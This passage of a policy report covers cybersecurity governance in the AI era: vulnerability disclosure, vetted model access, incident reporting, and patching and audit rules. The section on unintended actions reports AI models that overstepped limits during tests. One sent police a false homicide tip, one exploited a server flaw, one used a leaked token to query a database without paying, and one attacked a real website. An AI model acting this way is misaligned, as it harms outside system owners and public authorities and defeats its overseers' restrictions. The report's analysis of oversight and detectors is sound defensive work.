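|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers and open-source organisations | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | Only if someone volunteers them |
| China's 2021 rule | Providers of network products | All flaws they learn of | Yes |
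| CIRCIA, not yet in effect | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | Rarely |
| Gold Eagle | Volunteers | Flaws found with AI | Yes |

Flaws are most valuable for espionage when they are unfixed and attackers do not know about them. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, who describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. The order creating Gold Eagle gives a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government systems and breaks into foreign ones. The White House did not promise in its announcement that agencies would use submitted flaws only for defence.

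European law has a similar gap. In 2023 more than 50 security experts asked EU legislators to forbid agencies from using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting articles require confidentiality but don't ban these uses. European agencies have less incentive to exploit reported flaws than agencies in China or the United States, because manufacturers must report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about.

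The United States government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw unknown to the public submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat. Other agencies have five business days to declare an interest. They weigh the danger to users against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, and consider the effects on business and foreign relations. If they disagree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies votes. The government then tells the product's maker about the flaw, usually within seven business days, or keeps the flaw secret and reviews the decision after a year.

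The rules have exceptions for flaws that the government cannot disclose because of a contract with the company that sold them or an agreement with a foreign partner. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, ten of which agencies had already considered in an earlier year, but it did not publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot check the balance between disclosure and secrecy.

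Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense if nobody else is likely to find it. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, others find 5.7% of flaws before the first annual review. If the median time to rediscovery were 60 days, as assumed earlier for embargoes, the figure would be over 98%. If one in ten finders is hostile, attackers would have found roughly a third of the flaws by the review, compared with 0.6% at RAND's rate.

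Frequent rediscovery also reduces what the government gains from secrecy, because most finders report the flaw and the maker then fixes it. RAND found that exploits and the flaws they use lasted 6.9 years on average. If the median time to rediscovery were 60 days, the average would be less than three months, and after that the exploit would usually work only until the fix reached the target. The government would be leaving its own citizens exposed to keep a tool that might stop working before an operation was ready.

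A high rate of rediscovery favours disclosure however many flaws a program has, because it means attackers are likely to find the same flaws as an intelligence agency. This could happen if both use similar models. If they tend to find different flaws, the agency could reasonably argue that disclosing one flaw among hundreds achieves little, since fixing it would leave the attackers' flaws open.

The agency could also argue that its models are better than anyone else's, which would make the flaws it finds harder for others to rediscover. That may be true for a while, but the AI Security Institute's estimate for open-weight models suggests that the lead would last four to seven months, so an annual review would come too late. The board could instead have each secret expire after about three months, and review it early when a much stronger model becomes public. At either point, an agency that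 wanted to keep the flaw secret would have to show why others were still unlikely to find it.

A committee could not review every flaw this way, at least if Gold Eagle's submissions also went through the process. curl alone receives about ten reports a day. Flaws that outsiders submit for repair should therefore go straight to the software's maker, and the agencies should have no option to keep them. The agencies would lose some useful flaws, but they could still look for their own. This rule would also give companies a reason to take part, since few would want to help a government attack their customers.

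### When someone steals the collection

The NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years with a tool called EternalBlue. It lost control of the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England.

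Defensive agencies can lose information too. In January 2024, intruders used flaws in Ivanti software to get into a system where CISA, which warns others about exploited flaws, kept security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data.

A thief would learn more from Gold Eagle's queue than from the European platform, because the queue should contain many flaws that attackers do not know about. Gold Eagle has also checked which flaws are real and ranked them by importance, so the thief could skip the slow part of the work. When Gold Eagle launched, officials were still building a way to send the findings to participants without leaks.

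Under the European rules, if intruders compromise a national response team, the others may stop sending it reports until it is secure again. They may also stop using the platform if it is compromised. The security company AISLE (2026) used AI to review the platform's code before the first reports were due, and said it would continue. Such a review can find programming errors but does not protect against a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

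Technical details are safest if the government never receives them. Europe's early warning can be very short, and a national team rarely needs a working exploit to tell hospitals which feature to switch off. Governments could leave exploits with the manufacturer, or with the finder if the manufacturer cannot protect them, and delete any technical details they hold once most users have a fix. Gold Eagle needs more detail to confirm findings and spot duplicates, so it should store proofs separately from its ranked list and let few people see both.

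### What should a victim's report say about AI?

Nobody knows how common AI-run attacks are, but reports from victims could help to establish this. The Cyber Resilience Act's list of what manufacturers must report does not include AI. Mascellino reports that CISA's expanded form collects more detail, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue describes actions, such as stealing passwords, that either a person or a program could have carried out.

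Incident reports would produce better data if victims described what they observed instead of ticking a box to say whether AI was used. Speed alone proves little, because attackers have used ordinary scripts to guess passwords at high speed for decades. A company with weak defences might also prefer to blame sophisticated AI. Useful observations would include the time between steps, the number of systems attacked at once, and whether the attacker wrote new code within seconds of a failure. Analysts could compare these across many victims and revise their conclusions as they learned more.

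The victim will seldom know which model the attacker used. If the model ran on the attacker's own computer, the victim's records contain only the commands that arrived. One exception was in 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency response team identified the model behind the LameHug malware because the program sent its requests to a hosted copy of the open-weight model Qwen. More often only the AI developer can tell, as when Anthropic found the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, and the developer has to report it separately.

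By contrast, a victim should be able to say quickly what its own automated defences did. If they cut off a supplier's connection or shut down a hospital's booking system, other organisations may already be affected and could mistake the disruption for part of the attack. Investigators also need to know early whether those defences wiped a computer that held evidence.

| What the form asks | Who is likely to know | When to ask |
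|---|---|---|
| Which automated defences acted, whether their effects continue, and whether anyone overrode them | The victim, from its own records | 24 hours if others are affected, otherwise 72 hours |
| Whether the victim's own AI tools caused or spread the incident | The victim, after some investigation | 72 hours |
| Signs that the attacker used automation, and the evidence for them | The victim or its investigators | 72 hours, with later corrections |
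| The attacker's model | Usually the AI developer, sometimes investigators | Final report |

Each question should accept "unknown" as an answer, and the form should record whether the victim saw something directly, inferred it or heard it from a supplier. Otherwise an early guess could end up in official statistics. Even careful answers would over-represent closed models, so a rise in reports naming Claude or GPT might only mean that Anthropic and OpenAI had got better at catching attackers.

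More questions also take time from people trying to stop an attack. Software could fill in most of the first row from the defensive tool's records, though a person should check the answer before sending it, and small organisations may not have such a tool. CISA could try the questions on its voluntary form first and drop any that victims cannot answer reliably. In Europe, the Commission has the power to specify the format of reports, which may be enough to add optional fields. Making manufacturers answer questions beyond the Act's list would probably require a change in the law.

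## What duties fall on the companies whose models both sides use?

An attacker who uses a hosted model such as Claude or GPT sends every instruction to the company that runs it. The company may therefore notice an attack before the victim does. It may also sell the victim tools to stop it, and it decides which customers get its strongest models with fewer restrictions. So far, the law requires very little of these companies.

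### What the companies disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports describing misuse they have caught on their own services. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a detector for similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities. A ban may not stop attackers for long, because they can open another account under a false name or switch to another model.

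Outsiders can check only parts of such a report. If it lists technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attacker used, other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign listed none, and security researchers criticised the omission. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company can count the victims it did not notify or the cases it did not publish.

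The companies also publish test results for new models. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on its own risk scale, a level no earlier model had reached, according to *Policy Pulse*. Readers can compare such ratings with test results from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides less for comparison. *Policy Pulse* reported in June that the government had told the center to stop publishing evaluations, although its name is on the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

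### Who gets a model with fewer safeguards

A request for a working exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a penetration tester or a thief, so a company can either refuse both or find out who is asking. Anthropic, through its *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI, through its Daybreak scheme, now check the identity of customers who apply.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company loosens |
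|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Blocks on malware analysis, incident response and checking that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Blocks on authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Blocks on authorised attacks against critical systems such as power grids |
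| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Refusals of defensive work on some models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Refusals of authorised attack work, including on both Astra models; access to models specialised for security |

Ordinary customers can still use the standard models to review code and fix known flaws. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage even in its highest tier.

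Both companies require individuals to prove their identity. OpenAI also requires them to sign in with a physical security key. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check of the business's identity, followed by an internal review of its suitability.

Anthropic requires more evidence for Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

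Approved users give up some privacy. Anthropic stores their sessions by default, and its staff can review activity that automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it. OpenAI customers approved for Daybreak have to arrange an exemption separately. Stored sessions help the companies catch a tester who turns to crime, but they may also contain details of unfixed flaws, which would make them as attractive to a thief as Gold Eagle's queue.

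### The government's classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created the category of "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the government. The order, which also led to Gold Eagle, has the director of the NSA decide which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

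The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that classification lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not reveal the resulting framework (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It still had not done so by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Smaller AI developers were unhappy that only the major companies had seen it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

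The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if big developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Declining may be difficult in practice. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers after two White House offices asked it to, according to *Policy Pulse*. The Congressional Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer under such pressure has no public rule it can use to challenge it.

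### Does vetting favour large firms?

Limiting access to a model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before most attackers have an equally good tool. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre called Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview "responsible" for this reason. But open-weight developers keep working during a government review, so a full 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the estimated four-to-seven-month head start. The exception would be if the government used that time to protect important systems.

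Vetting also makes misuse harder, although OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A determined group could set up a front company or steal an approved user's account. Both companies therefore ask for stronger sign-in methods as well as proof of identity, and Anthropic bans long-lived access keys in the Defense tier from 15 December.

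The complaint about large firms began with Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. *Policy Pulse* summarises a ProMarket article by Madhavi Singh arguing that sharing information within such a group while excluding competitors may break US antitrust law. Anthropic had a good security reason to start with these companies, because a fix to their software protects many people, but that doesn't explain why their advantage should continue. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* moves Glasswing members into the top tier without a new review for current models, while every newcomer goes through an in-depth review.

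In September *Policy Pulse* objected that private vetting lists shut out independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, and that neither OpenAI nor Google had published its vetting criteria. Google was offering its security model only to "trusted defenders". The objection has since weakened for defensive work, because individuals can join the lowest tier at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days.

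Access limits still hinder people who look for flaws on their own. Maintainers increasingly want a working exploit with each report, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. OpenAI does not loosen restrictions on its strongest models for individual users. The companies could admit people with a record of confirmed CVEs and limit them to testing isolated copies of software, where a misused exploit would do less harm.

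Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A Chinese company subject to the two-day reporting rule would presumably struggle to get approval. These are reasonable security concerns, but a refused applicant can only reapply to the same company, which may sell a competing security product. If Anthropic and OpenAI published how many applicants they approve and refuse, by country and size, outsiders could at least see whether large firms are approved more often.

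### A false tip to the police

Providers are also responsible for what their models do when no attacker is involved. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street, although the page contained no description.

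According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them. The police then found the submission in the site's records, so in this case an outsider could confirm part of the company's account.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), although Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". If the 7 October date is correct, the delay lasted 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice what its model had done and another nine to tell the police.

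The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, and others came closer to hacking. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's server, so it found a flaw there and used it to run commands. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token, which works like a password, from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the required fee. Anthropic says that most of these cases were forms of "persistence", in which the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, and that they had minimal real-world impact.

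Anthropic had reported more serious incidents in July and September. It had told models in security tests that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. One of them attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). Being told it was a simulation does not fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Anthropic published that transcript, so other researchers can test its interpretation.

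*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that Anthropic added after those incidents. It blocks a model that tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It would probably not have stopped the false tip, because that test was supposed to use live websites. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and says that newer tools blocked every case it disclosed in October. Those tools have not yet been shown to work on behaviour that Anthropic has not already seen.

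### Who would have had to be told?

Neither of the two main laws on incidents at AI developers seems to have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Haiku 4.5, a small model, may fall below that threshold. The EU's AI Act requires reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it.

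| Rule | What the company must report | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk | California's emergency services office, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay; under the code, within 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
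| White House Accord | No known duty to report incidents; the companies promise audits and internal controls | None known |

SB 53 treats an AI-run cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Running commands on one university's server is far below that threshold. The European code explicitly mentions cyberattacks, so it might cover a similar intrusion if the consequences were serious enough. But under both, the company reports to a government office and is not required to tell the owner of the affected system.

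The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made at the White House in September 2026. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work without knowing which standards to apply.

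Those standards could require auditors to check how quickly a company notices its models' unintended actions. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce told TechCrunch that Anthropic's disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". An auditor could sample test records, look for actions on outside systems, and compare the results with the incidents the company found and the notices it sent.

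A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would have helped little in Philadelphia. Under a 72-hour deadline, the police would have heard by 1 October, six days earlier than they did. If Anthropic had also had to review the records of any test on live websites within a week, the police could have heard by 28 July. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that AI can do the first pass of such a review.

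Developers should therefore be required to review such tests promptly. They should also be required to notify the owner of an outside system within 72 hours of confirming that a model entered it without permission, changed its data or sent false information to a public authority. A broader notification duty would send website owners too many notices about harmless form entries.

Attacks by customers are harder to handle. A provider may see stolen passwords in a session without knowing whose they are, or mistake an authorised test for a crime. If it has good evidence of a real intrusion, it should warn the victim directly or through the national response team. The records from vetted access would help the provider tell tests from real attacks, since an approved tester should be able to show who authorised the work.

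### Models that nobody monitors

Duties to ban accounts, publish threat reports and warn victims don't protect against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, because the developer can't see how they use it. A law can still require the developer to test the model before release, when the results can affect the decision to publish.

The case for vetting a closed model's users also weakens as the model ages and open-weight models catch up. Once anyone can download a model of similar skill, vetting no longer keeps that skill from criminals who can afford the hardware, but it still delays honest researchers. OpenAI already loosens safeguards on some of its older models for Daybreak Blue users while keeping full safeguards on the newest. Both companies could commit to loosening a model's safeguards for defensive work whenever the AI Security Institute finds that an open-weight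 model has matched its skill.

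## What does a security audit prove when attackers are automated?

A buyer rarely knows which AI models attackers are using against a supplier, so it has to judge the supplier by its defences. The usual evidence is an audit report that may be months old, while attackers can turn a newly published fix into an attack within hours.

### What the current schemes check

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | How often |
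|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, such as who can open customer data. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months | Usually yearly, by custom |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working system for identifying and treating its security risks, with a sample of its controls | Full audit every three years, smaller ones at least yearly |
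| PCI DSS, the card-payment standard | Among other things, penetration tests from inside and outside the network, and scans for known flaws | Tests at least every 12 months and after major changes; scans at least every three months |
| DORA, the EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms | Threat-led tests, in which testers imitate likely attackers against live systems for at least 12 weeks | At least every three years as a rule, for firms that the authorities select |

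SOC 2 does not require a penetration test, and an ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages risk, so neither shows that the company's systems are free of serious flaws. DORA's threat-led test comes closest to a real attack, because most of the firm's defenders do not know about it in advance. It is also the rarest of these checks, but DORA requires all but the smallest firms to run simpler tests every year on systems that support important functions.

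### A month of exposure without a broken rule

The example below is an online shop that runs on WordPress, accepts card payments and installs updates by hand. The shop and its audit dates are invented, but the WordPress dates are real.

| Date in 2026 | Event | The shop's audit record |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Yearly penetration test | No serious findings |
| 30 June | The period covered by its SOC 2 report ends | No exceptions |
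| 1 July | Quarterly scan | Passed |
| 17 July | WordPress releases a fix for a critical flaw, and probing starts the same day | Unchanged |
| 19 July | Attackers are using working exploits | Unchanged |
| 17 August | The card standard's one-month limit for critical patches runs out | Still compliant if the shop patches today |

The flaw let an outsider run commands on a site without logging in. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first probing to 23:29 UTC on the day of the fix, and the first clear attack attempt to 13 minutes later. The shop could stay exposed for a month without breaking any rule.

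The penetration tester did nothing wrong in May. The flaw was probably already in the shop's software, since WordPress had to repair older versions too. But testers hired to check one shop rarely search WordPress itself for unknown flaws. That search has become cheap. Searchlight Cyber found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, using about ten hours and $25 of computing.

At this year's rate of more than 300 new CVEs a day, about 29,000 appear between two quarterly scans. If attackers eventually exploit 1.4% of them, that is roughly 400 flaws per quarter. Most will be in products that a given company does not run, but a scan done before the flaws were published cannot rule them out.

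An audit is better evidence of a company's habits than of its systems' current condition. The auditor could take every critical fix released during the year and record how long the company took to install it. A company that took two days each time in the spring would probably be quick in July as well. SOC 2 auditors already sample patching records, but they usually test them against the company's own policy, which may allow 30 days. Reporting the actual times, including the slowest, would give buyers information that stays useful for longer.

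### A patching rule for faster attackers

In June 2026 CISA replaced its patching rules for US civilian agencies, partly because AI may shorten the time between a fix and an attack. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, an order that those agencies must follow. The previous rule gave them 14 days for any recent flaw in the KEV catalog, whatever machine it was on, as Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. The new deadlines depend on four questions:

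- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the software, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations of answers. They fit into eight rows:

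| Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline if in KEV | Deadline if not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
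| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next upgrade |

A flaw with at least three of the four risk factors has a three-day deadline. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which may be years away. Agencies had to update their policies immediately, but the deadlines become fully binding only on 7 December 2026.

The long deadlines make the short ones easier to meet. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. CISA's Chris Butera thinks agencies can meet a three-day deadline,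 and says CISA chose it over 24 hours for that reason (AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*).

One agency's figures cannot settle this, but the broader record favours Beardsley. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median full fix took 43 days. However, those organisations were not all federal agencies, and they had no rule letting them postpone most other patches.

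The directive also depends on ratings that may not exist. According to the directive, CISA publishes ratings for automation and control for every CVE. When the directive came out, Garrity put the actual coverage at 45.8% in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. He works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings. Without a rating, an agency has to judge for itself whether attackers can automate an exploit, and the answer can change when a stronger AI model comes out.

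### Two flaws under the directive

Two examples show how the table works: the PHP flaw from October and a June flaw in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which controls the connections between a company's sites. The answers below on automation and control are inferences from public descriptions of the flaws, such as *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and from CISA's deadlines.

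| Flaw and machine | In KEV | Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP on a public web server, 21 October | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| The same server after the KEV listing on 26 October | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
| PHP on an internal server, 21 October | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| The same internal server after the listing | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
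| Cisco flaw, on any machine | Yes | Either | No | Partial | 14 days |

The deadlines were not yet fully binding in October. If they had been, an agency that found the flaw on a public server on the day of the fix would have had until 24 October, two days before CISA listed it. The listing mattered much more for internal servers, because it cut their deadline from 60 days to three.

An agency that cannot patch a machine in time may take it off the public internet, which can extend the deadline. For a flaw that is not in the catalog, like PHP's, the deadline moves from three days to 60. Once the flaw is in the catalog, taking the machine off the public internet does not extend the deadline, because an intruder already inside the network could still automate the attack.

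CISA gave agencies 14 days to fix the Cisco flaw but three days for a flaw in a LiteSpeed hosting plugin listed on the same day, probably because the LiteSpeed flaw gives an attacker control of the whole server, while the Cisco flaw lets an attacker create or overwrite files. ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026) attributes the longer Cisco deadline to the attacker having to log in first, but the LiteSpeed attacker also needs some existing access. If somebody showed how to use the overwritten files to gain full control, the deadline for an exposed Cisco machine would drop to three days.

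### Checking for an intruder who came first

Installing a fix does not remove an attacker who got in earlier. CISA therefore requires forensic triage for the most dangerous listed flaws: a quick examination of the machine to see whether somebody broke in before the patch. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises the recommended timetable, counted from the moment CISA lists the flaw:

| Hours after listing | What the agency does |
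|---|---|
| 0–2 | Identifies the affected machines and sets up communications that do not depend on them |
| 2–24 | Saves evidence, above all the contents of memory, and then installs the patch |
| 6–24 | Begins to contain affected systems without destroying evidence |
| 24–48 | Looks for unauthorised access, stolen data and ways back in |
| 48–72 | Writes a report and decides whether to escalate |

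The agency collects the evidence before patching because a patch often requires a restart, which erases the machine's memory. It leaves the analysis until afterwards, since waiting for a full analysis would leave the flaw open for another day or two.

Triage partly makes up for the KEV catalog's delays. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit PHP to 17 October, nine days before the listing and 12 before the agencies' deadline. Attackers had longer with the flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing websites. A hosting company saw attempts from 23 February 2026, about 64 days before any fix, according to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). Agencies that met the KEV deadline of 3 May could still have had an intruder for 69 days.

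But agencies don't have to look for an intruder until the same slow catalog, KEV, lists the flaw. An agency that patched its public PHP servers on 22 October would not yet have had to examine them, even though attacks had begun five days earlier. CISA should require triage whenever credible evidence shows that attackers used a serious flaw before its fix, whether or not the flaw is listed yet. Amazon's record of the PHP attempt would have been enough. Some examinations would be unnecessary because an attempt may fail, but KEV listings already count failed attempts.

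Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that flaws without a patch are another gap. Hosting companies dealt with the cPanel flaw by taking the tool offline. An agency could plan a similar step for each exposed system, and an auditor could check that it works.

Patching cannot stop every intrusion, and CISA admits that the directive concentrates on the edge of the network. CISA told Help Net Security (*CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*) that attackers inside the network use stolen passwords and badly configured systems more often than flaws in products. A federal agency could therefore meet every patching deadline and still lose its data to someone with a valid login.

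### Continuous assurance in FedRAMP

Continuous assurance means collecting and checking evidence about controls all the time, mostly by machine. The largest attempt is FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government. On its older route, Rev5, providers describe their controls at length, undergo a yearly assessment and scan for flaws every month. Under FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, they must demonstrate particular results, such as login methods that resist phishing, through automated checks wherever possible. The rules in late 2025 required providers of moderate-risk services to repeat automated checks at least every three days and to repeat checks involving a person every three months.

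When a buyer relies on a yearly test, the results are on average six months old. Running a check every three days cuts that average to 36 hours. Automated checks also cover every machine they can reach, whereas a visiting auditor looks at a sample.

Because of CISA's directive, FedRAMP will extend the flaw-handling rules developed for 20x to every certified service from 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned. In the June notice announcing the change, FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning "insufficient". Providers that need longer can work under a corrective plan, which all agencies will see. After 7 March 2027, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules.

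These rules are stricter than CISA's in one respect, because providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. Applied to CISA's table, that assumption would eliminate "next upgrade" as a deadline, because every automatable flaw has a deadline of 60 days or less. The assumption makes sense while AI keeps automating steps that used to need a person. But it could create a lot of work if a typical cloud provider resembles the agency that could postpone fixing 60% of its flaws. How much work depends largely on how easily providers can show that an exploit is hard to automate.

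FedRAMP lets cloud providers mitigate a flaw, for example by blocking the route to it from the internet, enough that it no longer needs a full repair. But a mitigation can fail unnoticed when somebody changes the network, so it needs its own automated check.

Frequent evidence can still mislead if the system that produces it is faulty. For example, a check may pass every three days because it tests the wrong server. Outside assessors are therefore still needed, but they should spend more of their time testing the checks themselves. An assessor could secretly switch off a control on a harmless test machine and time how long the provider's monitoring takes to report that the control is off.

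### Can an AI run the penetration test?

Skilled testers are expensive, which is one reason companies test once a year. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and did better than nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

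About 18% of the agent's findings were invalid, and it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Nobody knew how many flaws the network contained, so the study could rank the testers but could not measure how many flaws they all missed. Today's models are much stronger, and cheap enough for a company to test every week.

False findings are a nuisance in an audit, but missed flaws are worse because they mislead the buyer. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a successful break-in by an AI tool than to a clean result. If the tool breaks in and leaves a reproducible exploit, it hardly matters that an AI found the flaw. A clean result may mean only that the tool was weak, ran out of computing budget or never reached the important systems.

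The company could make a clean result more informative by having an outsider plant flaws before the test, but the assurance would still be limited. If the outsider plants ten flaws and the tool finds them all, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it finds more than about 74% of similar flaws (0.74 to the power of ten is about 0.05). Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones. Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because runs of the same model tend to miss the same flaws.

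A clean result also goes out of date when better models appear. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve. The test report should state the model, its safeguards and its computing budget, and the company should repeat the test whenever a much stronger model becomes widely available.

An instruction to the model is not enough to protect live systems, as Anthropic's misconfigured security tests showed. Network controls outside the model should block every address the customer has not approved, and somebody should be able to stop the test at any time. Ghanem's rule that each live target needs explicit permission would slow a weekly test, but the company could run most attacks on a copy of the system and test only the important findings on the live one.

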